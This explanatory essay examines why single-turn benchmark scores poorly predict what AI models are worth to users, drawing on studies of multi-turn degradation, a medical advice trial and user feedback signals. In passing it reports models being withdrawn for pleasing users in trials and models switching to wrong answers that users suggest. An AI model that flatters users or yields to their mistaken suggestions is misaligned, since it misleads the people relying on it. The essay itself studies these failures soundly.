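# Why single-turn benchmarks miss the value users get from AI models, and how to evaluate multi-step behaviour that varies between runs

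## What a single-turn benchmark measures and what user value means

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring how well an AI model does them. Companies that build large language models (the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) publish benchmark scores with new releases, and readers tend to take a higher score as a sign of a more useful product. Many of the best-known scores come from single-turn benchmarks, in which the model receives a complete question, replies once, and gets a mark for that reply.

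Much everyday use differs from a single-turn benchmark. People explain what they want a piece at a time, or give the model a job that takes dozens of steps, and the same request can turn out well one day and badly the next. How well a model's score indicates its value to users depends on what the score measures and what "value" means.

### One question, taken apart

GSM8K is a widely used 2021 set of grade-school mathematics problems. Here is a similar, invented question: a baker makes 48 rolls, sells half of them in the morning and a third of the rest in the afternoon; how many are left? The model writes out some working and ends with a number. A program extracts that number and compares it with the stored answer, 16. The model's score is the percentage of questions where the two match, with no partial credit. Researchers call this scoring rule "exact match".

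*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) splits any benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering short word problems, and the metric is exact match. Anyone can download and inspect the files for the task and the metric, but the claim that they measure the phenomenon needs a supporting argument.

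Developers have good reasons to like single-turn benchmarks. The questions have clear correct answers, so no person has to read the replies, and marking a thousand of them costs little. Another laboratory can put the same questions to a different model and compare the results directly. Ding and Tan (2026) argue for a different kind of evaluation in *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Interaction*, but accept that benchmarks allow standardised comparison at scale. A study with real users takes longer and costs more, and two companies that recruit different people can't easily compare their results.

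### Sampling, agents and runs

A model can answer the same question differently each time. At every step it assigns a number to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software around the model turns those numbers into probabilities and draws one token at random, a procedure called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If token *i* has the number *z<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

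*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*)

Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, and their numbers differ by 2. At a temperature of 1, the software picks the token with the higher number 88% of the time. Halving the temperature raises that to 98%, and doubling it lowers it to 73%. As the temperature approaches zero, the figure approaches 100%. An unlikely token early in a reply can change the rest of it, so a model might answer the baker question with 16 in nine runs and 24 in a tenth, and a benchmark that asks once would record only one of those ten answers.

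There is more room for this when the model acts as well as writes. An agent is a model together with the software that lets it take actions in an environment such as a web browser or a database. The scaffold is the part of that software that supplies tools, memory and instructions. In τ-bench, which the company Sierra introduced in 2024, the agent plays, for example, an airline's customer-service representative. It talks with a simulated user (a second language model told to play the customer), looks up and changes records in a database, and must follow a policy document. The scaffold passes the customer's latest message to the model, carries out whatever database query the model writes, feeds back the result, and repeats. A run is one complete attempt at a task, and a trajectory is the full record of a run, including every message, action and response.

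A single-turn evaluation can involve many steps. *ShellBench* (2026) describes GAIA as a set of 466 questions that require browsing, reading files or several stages of reasoning, and that are graded only on a short final answer. The agent may take fifty actions to answer a question, but it receives the full question at the start and no further input from the user.

### Three meanings of value

User value can mean satisfaction, as when a person likes the reply, rates it well or comes back. It can mean a better outcome, such as an improved essay, a correct diagnosis or a student passing. It can also mean economic benefit, as when a person or firm saves time or money, or produces more to sell.

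Personal advice shows how acceptance and outcomes can differ. Luettgau and colleagues had people talk with an AI system for 20 minutes about matters such as health, careers and relationships, and the participants later reported following its advice, according to *Tailored to you* (2026). This suggests, but doesn't prove, that they thought well of the advice. The 2025 paper, which *Who's in Charge?* (2026) also cites, states in its title that people follow the advice "but it does not improve their well-being". The system would therefore do well on a measure of acceptance but not on a measure of outcomes, and neither measure involves money.

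At work, the meanings of user value are closer but still distinct. Anthropic's June Economic Index report (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their usage. It found that 86% reported gains in speed and 69% gains in quality, but only 27% reported saving money on services they would otherwise have bought. These are the impressions of fairly regular users, since the survey team excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period. Buying fewer services is only one way to benefit economically, but a worker can finish a report sooner without reducing anyone's costs.

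### From score to value

To get from "95% on this benchmark" to "worth paying for", one has to assume all of the following:

1. The test tasks resemble the tasks people bring.
2. The user conveys the task as fully as the test question does.
3. One run represents all runs.
4. A pass from the grader (the program, model or person that decides whether a run succeeded) means work that somebody can use.
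5. Usable work saves time or money.

There is more data on the assumption that test tasks resemble real ones than on the other assumptions, and it is discussed separately below. The others can fail even when the tasks match perfectly.

Take conveying the task. The baker question contains every fact the model needs, because its writer knew what the answer would depend on. Real users differ in how well they manage this. In *Learning curves*, its Economic Index report of March, Anthropic (2026) studied a million conversations from the previous month. People who had used Claude for six months or more succeeded at a higher rate than newer users, and PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* notes that the gap survived controls for the type of task, the model and the country. Some of it may be selection, since people for whom Claude worked badly had probably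 left before six months were up. But if even part of it is skill, then the same model on the same kind of task is worth more to one person than to another, and a benchmark with ready-made questions can't register that. (Models also tend to do worse when the facts arrive over several messages.)

An average score of 80% can describe two very different models. One solves the same 80% of tasks on every run and never solves the rest, while the other solves each task on 80% of runs. A firm could avoid using the first model for the tasks it fails, but the second could fail on any task. A benchmark that runs each task only once can't distinguish these models, so evaluators have developed separate measures of whether a model succeeds at least once in several runs and whether it succeeds in all of them.

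Graders sometimes pass bad work and sometimes fail good work. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) examines trajectories from τ-bench's airline tasks, looking for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks that more capable agents failed more often than weaker ones. Both patterns suggest a fault in the task. The original benchmark had counted a good deal of competent work as failure, and on the corrected subset the average rate at which models succeeded in all five runs rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

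The opposite error is to pass work that doesn't help the user. Ding and Tan invent an example in which a beginner asks why a piece of code plays no sound. One model explains that programs need consistent variable names. The other tells the beginner to check that the name inside a particular function matches the one created earlier. When the beginner still can't fix it, the first model restates the principle, while the second explains which line to find and what to compare. Every reply is correct, so a grader that checks correctness could well pass both models, even though only the second has brought the beginner closer to getting the code to play sound.

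Finally, even usable work needs someone to accept and use it. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that output per person rose as staff adopted agents, but that reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical employees half their working week. Anthropic is among the heaviest users of AI, so the figure won't apply to an ordinary office, but checking takes time anywhere. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) points out that intended users can also abandon an agent that passes every benchmark, and no benchmark would detect this.

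How much a weak assumption matters depends on the claim. Single-turn scores can be a reasonable basis for shortlisting models, because a shortlist only needs the order to be right, and a weakness that affects the models equally doesn't change their order. The same weakness can still make a forecast of how many hours a model will save wrong, so the scores can be a poor basis for a budget.

### Construct validity

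Psychologists faced this problem before computer scientists did, because they cannot measure intelligence or personality directly. They judge tests by their construct validity, which Bean and colleagues define for benchmarks as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon it targets. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out the two classic checks. Scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and the pattern of scores should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). Several mathematics benchmarks could pass both checks, but this would show only that they measure mathematics. Evidence about user value has to come from how well scores predict what happens when people use the model.

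Bean and colleagues checked how often benchmark builders supply evidence of any kind. They started from 46,114 articles in the proceedings of six leading conferences, the latest from 2024, and 29 expert reviewers assessed the 445 that introduced a relevant benchmark. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 81.3% used exact match for at least part of the scoring. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so in the rest a reader can't tell a real difference from luck. Evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure accompanied 53.4%. Most articles defined the phenomenon they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

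The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference, and agreement between two reviewers coding the same article was moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Neither limit seems large enough to overturn the main pattern.

They judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, though they think some of the rise in scores over the years probably reflects models having seen the questions in training. They become uneasy when people extend the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning", and extending it to user value is an even bigger stretch.

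### What benchmarks test and what people ask for

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared benchmarks with the labour market. They took 43 agent benchmarks and used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and work activities. Human annotators checked 90 of the matches and agreed with about nine in ten. The tasks pile up in computing and mathematics, which by the researchers' count accounts for 7.6% of US employment. (Anthropic puts the same group at 4%, which makes the mismatch larger.) Other fields do most of their work on computers too and hardly appear:

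| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues attribute this to benchmark builders favouring work that is easy to specify in writing and easy to check. They also concede the best defence of the status quo: software can do jobs in many other fields, so programming skill may carry over to them. That assumption is plausible, but a programming test doesn't check it.

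Besides employment, another yardstick is what people type into chatbots, and little of what they type into ChatGPT is about programming. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations up to July 2025. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of them, and more than 70% of use was unrelated to work. Programming accounts for 4.2% of messages, according to passages of the study quoted in National Review. Writing accounts for 40% of work-related messages, and about two-thirds of writing requests ask the model to edit, translate or criticise the user's own text. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the same three uses still led a year later, and that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task at work as outside it.

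Editing a draft is a common request that is hard to score by exact match. The University of Sydney's *What are people actually doing with AI?* describes how Justin Miller and Wenjia Tang sorted the most frequent tasks in a collection of over four million Claude prompts into six capabilities, with some tasks counted under more than one. Reviewing work came second at 58.9%, behind technical assistance at 65.1%. As of May 2025, they found no major benchmark that tested reviewing work.

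The size of the mismatch depends on which company's users are considered. Computing and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of Claude usage, so a benchmark suite heavy with code fits Claude's users much better than ChatGPT's. Part of that contrast comes from what the companies count. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, and OpenAI acknowledges that the figures therefore probably understate technical use. The companies also classify conversations differently, as *Where can AI be used?* (2026) shows, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

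Outsiders have little data to check any of this against. Anka Reuel of Stanford, quoted in MIT Media Lab's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, co-leads an effort to pool seven datasets of conversations that users agreed to share. Anthropic warns in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that public datasets lean towards casual use. Surveys at least don't depend on the companies' logs. According to *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), the activities people reported most often in a 2026 survey by Ofcom, the British regulator, were work, study and general information-seeking, which broadly agrees with the logs.

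Usage data also show how people go about a task, which depends as much on the product as on the request. In Anthropic's June figures, the median chat conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds. In Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, the median session that produced one contained a single human prompt, and the agent did the rest on its own. A single-turn benchmark resembles the opening of the Claude Code session and has no counterpart to the other 12 rounds of the chat conversation.

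## How performance changes when a task is worked out in conversation

People often leave facts out of their first message and supply them later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* by having a simulated user reveal questions from single-turn benchmarks a piece at a time. The 15 models they tested scored 39% lower on average than when they received the whole question at once. Several later studies reuse the paper's tasks. A randomised trial with 1,298 members of the public found an even larger drop, much of which happened after the model had mentioned a right answer.

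### Splitting a question into a conversation

One of the questions, from GSM8K, concerns a boy called Jay who is making snowballs. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long will it take him to have 60? Melting removes 8 an hour, so the pile grows by 12 an hour and the answer is five hours. Laban and colleagues divided the question into five parts, roughly as follows:

1. How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
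2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60 in total.
5. Every 15 minutes, 2 of them melt.

A model that answers after the fourth part will get three hours, which is correct given the facts so far. When the fifth part arrives, the model has to discard that answer.

A language model drafted each split by cutting the question into segments and rewording them as separate remarks. The first remark always states the goal, and the rest make sense in any order. The researchers discarded questions with fewer than three segments. They ran each remaining question ten times in its original wording, ten times with all the parts in a single message, and ten times with the parts shuffled within that message. If either split version scored less than 80% of the original's score, they dropped the question, since the split had probably lost information. Finally, two of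 the researchers reviewed every split by hand.

A small model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It sees all the parts and reveals at most one per turn, choosing whichever best fits the conversation, so a model that asks how many snowballs Jay needs should get that fact next. Nobody tells the model under test that more facts are coming. Whenever it attempts an answer, the original benchmark's grader marks it. The conversation ends when the model answers correctly or the user has nothing left to reveal, and the model is scored on its best attempt. The researchers checked a sample of conversations by hand and found that errors in this setup had hurt the model under test in fewer than 2% of them.

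The experiment compares the split conversation with the original question, and also with a control in which the model receives all the reworded parts in one message. If the rewording had damaged the questions, scores would already fall in the control. About 600 questions cover six tasks, and every model had ten runs at each question in each condition, which comes to more than 200,000 simulated conversations. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the study, scored as follows (out of 100):

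| Task | Original question | All parts in one message | One part per message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Writing database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captioning tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across the 15 models, scores in the control averaged 95.1% of the scores on the original questions, so rewording explains little of the 39% fall. With one part per message, scores averaged 61% of the originals. The fall is relative, so a model that scored 90 on the original questions would drop to about 55. Strong models lost about as large a share of their scores as weak ones. The two "reasoning" models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before replying, did no better than the others.

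### Aptitude and unreliability

With ten runs per question, Laban and colleagues could ask whether models had become less able or less consistent. They define two measures for each question. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the model's scores over its runs, so it describes a good run. Unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. If *S* is the set of scores and *P*<sub>90</sub> and *P*<sub>10</sub> are its 90th and 10th percentiles, then

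aptitude = *P*<sub>90</sub>(*S*)

unreliability = *P*<sub>90</sub>(*S*) − *P*<sub>10</sub>(*S*)

Aptitude and unreliability are then averaged over all the questions. They can differ between models with the same average score, like the pair with 80% described earlier. For example, two models could each average 60% on ten questions. If one passes the same six in every run, it has an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. If the other always fails one question and passes each of the rest in six or seven runs out of ten, it scores 90 on both measures.

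When the 15 models worked through the questions in conversation instead of receiving each one in a single message, their aptitude fell by 16% on average and their unreliability rose by 112%. Scores from good and bad runs at the same question differed by about 50 points in conversation. The more able models were also more reliable with a single message, but all the models were about equally unreliable in conversation.

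Aptitude and unreliability are crude measures on four of the six tasks, which allow only a pass or a fail. A question that a model passes in eight runs out of ten gets an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, and so does a question that it passes in two runs out of ten. The model could get much worse without either number changing. The small fall in aptitude therefore shows that models can still find the answer in some runs, not that they keep nearly all their ability and only become erratic. That matters to a developer who can try many times and keep the best result, but the average is more useful to someone who asks once.

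The loss appears as soon as there is a second message. In a smaller experiment, the researchers split each of 31 questions into two to eight parts. GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 with one message to 49 with two and 71 with eight. They chose questions long enough to split into eight parts, so even half a question contained a lot of information. Unreliability might rise less steeply with simpler questions.

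Several obvious remedies did little. Setting the temperature to zero made models more reliable when they got everything at once, but in conversation their unreliability stayed at around 30, because small early differences still build up. Warning the model that the facts would come gradually raised scores by about 1%. Having the user repeat all the earlier facts with each new one raised scores by 15–20%, but they were still lower than the single-message scores. When a conversation has gone wrong, Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to summarise everything they have requested, and to paste the summary into a new conversation.

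### Why models lose their way

Laban and colleagues identify four causes from the trajectories. Models attempt a full answer too early and fill in missing details with guesses. They then keep their wrong answers and patch them, which makes the answers longer. They also give too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. Finally, they write long replies, which contain more guesses that they can later wrongly treat as part of the user's request.

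In the code and mathematics tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 points when the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This suggests that answering too early lowers performance, but a model that waits also has more facts when it answers, and some questions may be harder and also prompt early answers.

A better test is to change the model's earlier replies and measure the effect on its final answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, and replaced every earlier reply by the model with the word "Acknowledged". The same model then wrote its final answer again. If its own replies had caused the lower scores, removing them should raise the scores. Over 2,973 conversations, the average rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a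 small part of the loss, since the five models had lost between 0.14 and 0.22 when the task was spread over several messages instead of given in one.

The average combines large gains and large losses. Scores for calling software tools rose by 0.22, while those for code fell by 0.13, presumably because a half-finished program is worth keeping. On pass/fail tasks, removing the replies turned 51% of failures into passes and 15% of passes into failures. Some of those answers would have changed on any second attempt, but in a smaller check on one model, Qwen3-14B, removing the replies worked much better than simply rerunning the conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) also describes a partial recovery on split mathematics problems. In one kind of failure, a detail the model invented in an early reply carried through to the final answer.

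Forgetting seems to be only a small part of why models do worse in conversation. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini a memory system that stores and retrieves facts from the conversation, and its average score rose only from 53.6 to 56.5. They then had a second model rewrite the whole conversation as one complete request, using rules it had drawn from a few earlier failures. This raised the average to 73.9. The conversation already contained the facts, and much of the difficulty lay in working out what request they made when combined.

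Liu and colleagues go further and argue that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap, because a user's fragmentary messages are inherently ambiguous. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) report results in *Found in Conversation* that are hard to reconcile with this. They trained small models to reproduce in conversation the answers those models gave when they had the complete question, and the models reached 92–100% of their single-message performance. Some real requests may be too ambiguous for any model, but the ones in these tests evidently aren't.

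### Newer models

All 15 original models now have successors. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The models improved most on Python code, where some lost only 10 to 20%. According to the article, the new figure is measured against giving the model all the parts in one message, whereas the earlier 39% was measured against giving it the original question. Measured the new way, the original loss would have been roughly 36%, so the improvement may be half as large as it looks.

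Other teams have found large losses too. Liu and colleagues put the parts in a logical order and used only the four pass-or-fail tasks, but GPT-5.2's score still fell from just over 90% to 48.5%. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 414 of the original tasks. The average score fell from 91.7% to 55.4%.

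These averages hide big differences between tasks. In the test by Chen, Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna lost only 3 points on code but more than 50 on database queries. The researchers suggest that recent work on coding assistants has made models better at conversations about code in particular. The database results look odd, though, because seven of the eight models, including both the small Qwen3-8B and Sonnet 5, scored between 36% and 43%. When models of such different strength score so similarly, something in the questions or the grading may be lowering all their scores.

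The size of the loss also depends on how researchers set up the test. GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 30 points in that study and 14 in the one by Li and colleagues, who included captions and summaries and found summaries the most stable task. The choice of control can also determine whether a study reports a loss or a gain. In *SCB* (2026), a benchmark of spoken conversation, GPT-4o Realtime scored 76.6% when it received a question in parts. That was 5 points lower than when it received all the parts together, but 6.6 points higher than on the original question.

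Some models lose little performance in other kinds of conversation. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) uses mathematics problems with missing facts that the model has to ask for. GPT-5-mini did as well over several turns as in one, and Gemini-3-Flash did nearly as well, but two Qwen3 models did much worse over several turns on the harder problems. In *ToolTurns* (2026), users make a series of requests, and each follow-up is a new task that builds on the previous one. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 74.7% of opening requests and 68.6% of second follow-ups. Even that drop may not be due to the conversation, because the grader couldn't see the results of earlier tool calls and might have marked down answers that reused them.

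The best models of 2026 can hold a conversation about code, and some can request missing information when a task requires it. But they still do much worse on other tasks when they receive the facts gradually, without instructions to wait for the rest.

### How realistic the simulated conversations are

Models may do better in real conversations than in the experiment by Laban and colleagues, who call it a stress test and think that real conversations probably go worse. Their simulated user seldom objects to anything. If a model assumes that snowballs don't melt and answers "three hours", the user supplies the next fact, and Liu and colleagues argue that models tend to take such a reply as agreement. A real person would often point out the mistake. The design also withholds facts in every conversation, whereas some people put everything in their first message. In most of the tasks, a new fact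 can change the entire answer, and Laban and colleagues expect less trouble with requests that divide neatly into separate jobs.

In other ways the simulation makes the task too easy. Unless a correct answer ends the conversation early, the model has received all the facts by the end, and they are all true. Simulated users don't misuse technical terms or give up in frustration. The model is also scored on its best attempt, so a lucky guess in its second message counts as a success even if it would have abandoned that answer by the fifth.

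These simulated users also don't change their minds, as real users often do. Chen, Chen and colleagues added changes of mind to the tasks. In one example, a user who is buying four bags wonders aloud about buying two, then decides to stay with four. The correct answer stays the same, but across the tasks, a rejected idea like this lowered models' scores by 8 points beyond the loss from splitting the question. Two harmless clarifying questions in the same place lowered them by about 4 points. In about 60% of the new errors after a rejected idea, the final answer included what the user had rejected. When users raised and rejected four ideas in a row, the four models in that experiment lost 21 points.

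The net effect of these biases depends on how often people correct a model and how often they change course. A simulation fixes both rates in advance, so researchers have to observe real users to find the net effect.

### Members of the public with a medical problem

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) is the most careful test of this kind. Bean also led the review of 445 benchmark papers described earlier. The test ran in Britain between August and October 2024, and each of its 1,298 adult participants received one or two of ten medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to imagine they were the patient, list the conditions they thought relevant, and choose what to do on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

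Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the scenarios, listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses.

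The researchers also gave the scenarios straight to the models, and they searched the conversations for every condition that a model had mentioned. This makes it possible to see where right answers went missing:

| At least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
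| In the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people who had a model to help them. All four groups did about equally poorly at deciding what to do. Overall, 43% of their responses were right, and people tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The models alone averaged only 56.3% on the same question.

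The fall from about 95% to about 69% came from what people told the models and how the models interpreted it. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Patients don't know which symptoms matter, so doctors ask, and they learn a great deal from the answers. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and interviewing the patient matched the final one in 66 cases.

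The models also made errors. In two conversations, a model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones when the participant gave more details. In two others, the model focused on a single term that had little to do with the problem. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

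The larger loss came afterwards, between the model's suggestions and the participant's answer. Models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of those were right. Participants then listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, so their choices were hardly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. This is understandable, since a person who could tell a migraine from a bleed would have had less need of the model. Some participants also narrowed the conversation by asking questions such as whether stress could be the cause.

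Could an exam have predicted any of this? The researchers picked out 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark drawn from medical licensing exams. The models typically reached the pass mark of about 60%. But how well a model did on the questions for a scenario was largely unrelated to how well people did on that scenario with its help, and in several cases a score above 80% went with human results below 20%. An exam question does in advance the very things that went wrong in the trial. Its writer has picked out the important symptoms and put them in medical language, and no patient has to decide which suggestion to believe. The scores were good evidence of medical knowledge, and the participants' problem lay elsewhere. (Simulated patients didn't predict the human results well either.)

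The trial was artificial in its own way, since the participants weren't ill and were paid £2.25 to work from a written description. A real patient might take more care or might panic, and would also know things that no scenario mentions, such as how today's headache compares with last month's. The figure for the models alone is also inflated, because they received a full account written by doctors, which no patient would type. The difference between that account and an ordinary person's message explains part of the first loss. None of this affects the comparison with the control group, who worked from the same scenarios under the same conditions.

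### Other subjects and newer models

The pattern also appears outside medicine. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, into conversations. People discussed each question with GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B before answering. Across 7,336 conversations, a model's accuracy when it answered alone failed to predict the accuracy of people who used it, and the two differed significantly in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The questions were complete from the start, so the difference can't come only from facts that people didn't have or didn't think important.

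The two models in *ChatBench*, like those in the medical trial, are long out of date. Better models might reduce either of the losses that the trial found. They could recover facts that the patient had left out by asking about other symptoms before giving advice, or leave the patient less to get wrong by giving a single clear recommendation with reasons. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether real users will benefit. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* examines whether models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude ask the key questions first, but it presents this as a structured demonstration and cites the same trial for evidence about patients.

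The trial's percentages shouldn't be applied to the chatbots of late 2026, but its method transfers better. Anyone testing a new medical chatbot can measure how often the right answer comes up in the conversation separately from how often the person leaves with it, which is useful because the two kinds of failure have different remedies.

### When feedback rescues a wrong answer

Single-turn tests can also make a model look worse than it is, because they don't allow a second try. When a function written by the model crashes, a programmer will paste in the error message and ask for a correction. If the second version works, the programmer has lost a minute or two, but a benchmark that marks only the first reply would record a failure.

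There is evidence that such second tries help. *MINT*, a 2023 benchmark by Xingyao Wang and colleagues, tested 20 models that could use tools and receive comments over several turns. Each turn of tool use raised success by 1 to 8 percentage points, and ordinary-language comments from GPT-4, acting as the user, raised it by 2 to 17. These models are even older than those in the medical trial, so the figures are not a guide to the size of the gains in current models, but coding agents now rely on the same mechanism when they run their own programs and read the errors.

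In a similar test, Laban and colleagues ended their split conversations by having the user tell the model that its answers so far had been wrong, restate all the facts, and ask for one more attempt. Scores rose, but remained lower than when the user gave all the facts in a single message. In the medical trial, too, some participants noticed that the model had gone off track and corrected it.

These findings are compatible with the losses described above, because the later messages contain different kinds of information. An error message contains information the model had no way of knowing, while the simulated user in the split conversations only supplies later what the original question would have included from the start. Whether a conversation helps or harms therefore depends a good deal on whether the later messages add information that the complete question lacked.

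How performance changes also depends on whether the person can recognise a mistake. Anyone can see that a program has crashed, but a patient can't easily tell a mistaken diagnosis from a correct one and may push the model in the wrong direction. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) describes a test of 17 models on clinical questions, in which the possible answers were suggested one at a time. Models that had at first declined to choose an answer then switched to a wrong suggestion almost as readily as to a right one. An evaluation in which the simulated user always knows the right answer would therefore overstate how well the same model serves a patient.

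## What user satisfaction measures, and where it departs from usefulness

People can be happy with a wrong answer if they don't recognise the mistake. Satisfaction is therefore a better guide to usefulness for requests where users can recognise mistakes, but companies rely on it for nearly all requests because users reveal it through ordinary use. The risks became clear in April 2025, when OpenAI had to withdraw a model that people had liked in trials.

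### Buttons, votes, surveys and behaviour

Most chatbots put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. A press of the button refers to one particular reply and comes while the user's reaction is fresh. But it does nothing for the user's task, so few people bother. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, searched 40,000 sessions with a popular Chinese AI assistant for signs of dissatisfaction:

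| Sign | Number found |
| --- | --- |
| Repeating the question | 10,337 |
| Rephrasing the question | 4,773 |
| Responding too fast to have read the reply | 756 |
| Complaining | 199 |
| Dismissing the reply | 187 |
| Pressing "dislike" | 65 |

Signs of dissatisfaction in the conversation are far more common than dislikes, but harder to interpret. Someone who enters the same request for a birthday poem twice may have disliked the first poem or may want another. The skimming rule flags a user who sends the next message within 30 seconds and in less than 0.15 seconds per character of the reply (15 seconds for a 100-character reply). A user could look dissatisfied after reading only the first line, even if that was all they needed. If a wrong answer convinces the user, none of these signs will appear.

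In a pairwise vote, a person sees two replies to the same request and picks the better one. Strict and lenient raters count equally because each only compares the two replies. However, people normally see one reply at a time, and a vote doesn't record whether either reply was useful. Arena, which runs the best-known public leaderboard based on such votes, reports in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that people voting in the middle of a conversation favoured the reply on the left, and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena has corrected for both biases since May 2026.

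Surveys after a session can ask people for their reasons, but they are expensive. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, cites a review of 548 user experience studies in which the median study had 20 participants. A single rating for a whole session can't show which reply caused a problem. People can also misjudge practical benefits, as when software developers feel that AI is making them faster while it is slowing them down.

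Continued use reflects a judgement that people form over many sessions, and it takes at least some of their time. But people also keep using a product out of habit, or because their employer chose it. Leaving a single conversation is ambiguous, because people leave both when they have their answer and when they give up. The reason is clearer if they complained first. In a sample of 2,000 complaints in *UXBench*, more than 83% of the conversations ended immediately after the assistant made a poor attempt to put things right.

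Since real feedback is scarce, it would help if a language model could predict it. Hong and colleagues gave 26 models a set of replies, half of which users had liked and half of which they had disliked, and asked the models to tell them apart. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 75.3% correct. It recognised 89.1% of the liked replies but only 61.5% of the disliked ones, and DeepSeek V3 recognised just 11.6% of the disliked ones. A smaller model that the team trained on about 17,000 real reactions recognised 72.4% of them. An off-the-shelf AI judge will therefore tend to report happier users than a product really has. (Ratings from simulated users depend in addition on how well the simulation resembles people.)

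### What people complain about

The 1,000 cases in *UXBench Pro* come from 71,221 sessions in which users had given explicit negative feedback. All the users had agreed to let researchers use their logs. The team removed duplicates and garbled messages, screened out unsafe content, and had a language model rewrite the queries to protect privacy. Language models then debated each session, with one arguing to keep it and three critics considering whether the question was a fair challenge and whether the reply was really deficient. This kept 58.5% of the sessions. Finally, the team capped the number of cases from common task types, and ten people reviewed the result.

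Excessive length, misread intent and incomplete work accounted for 63.8% of the cases, while factual errors accounted for 6.8%.

A benchmark that marks only correctness would miss many of these failures. Exact match gives full credit for the baker question whether the model writes 16 after two lines of working or two pages. Misread intent seldom comes up because benchmark questions are written to have only one meaning. Incomplete work is easier to catch if the grader checks everything the user asked for, not only the final answer.

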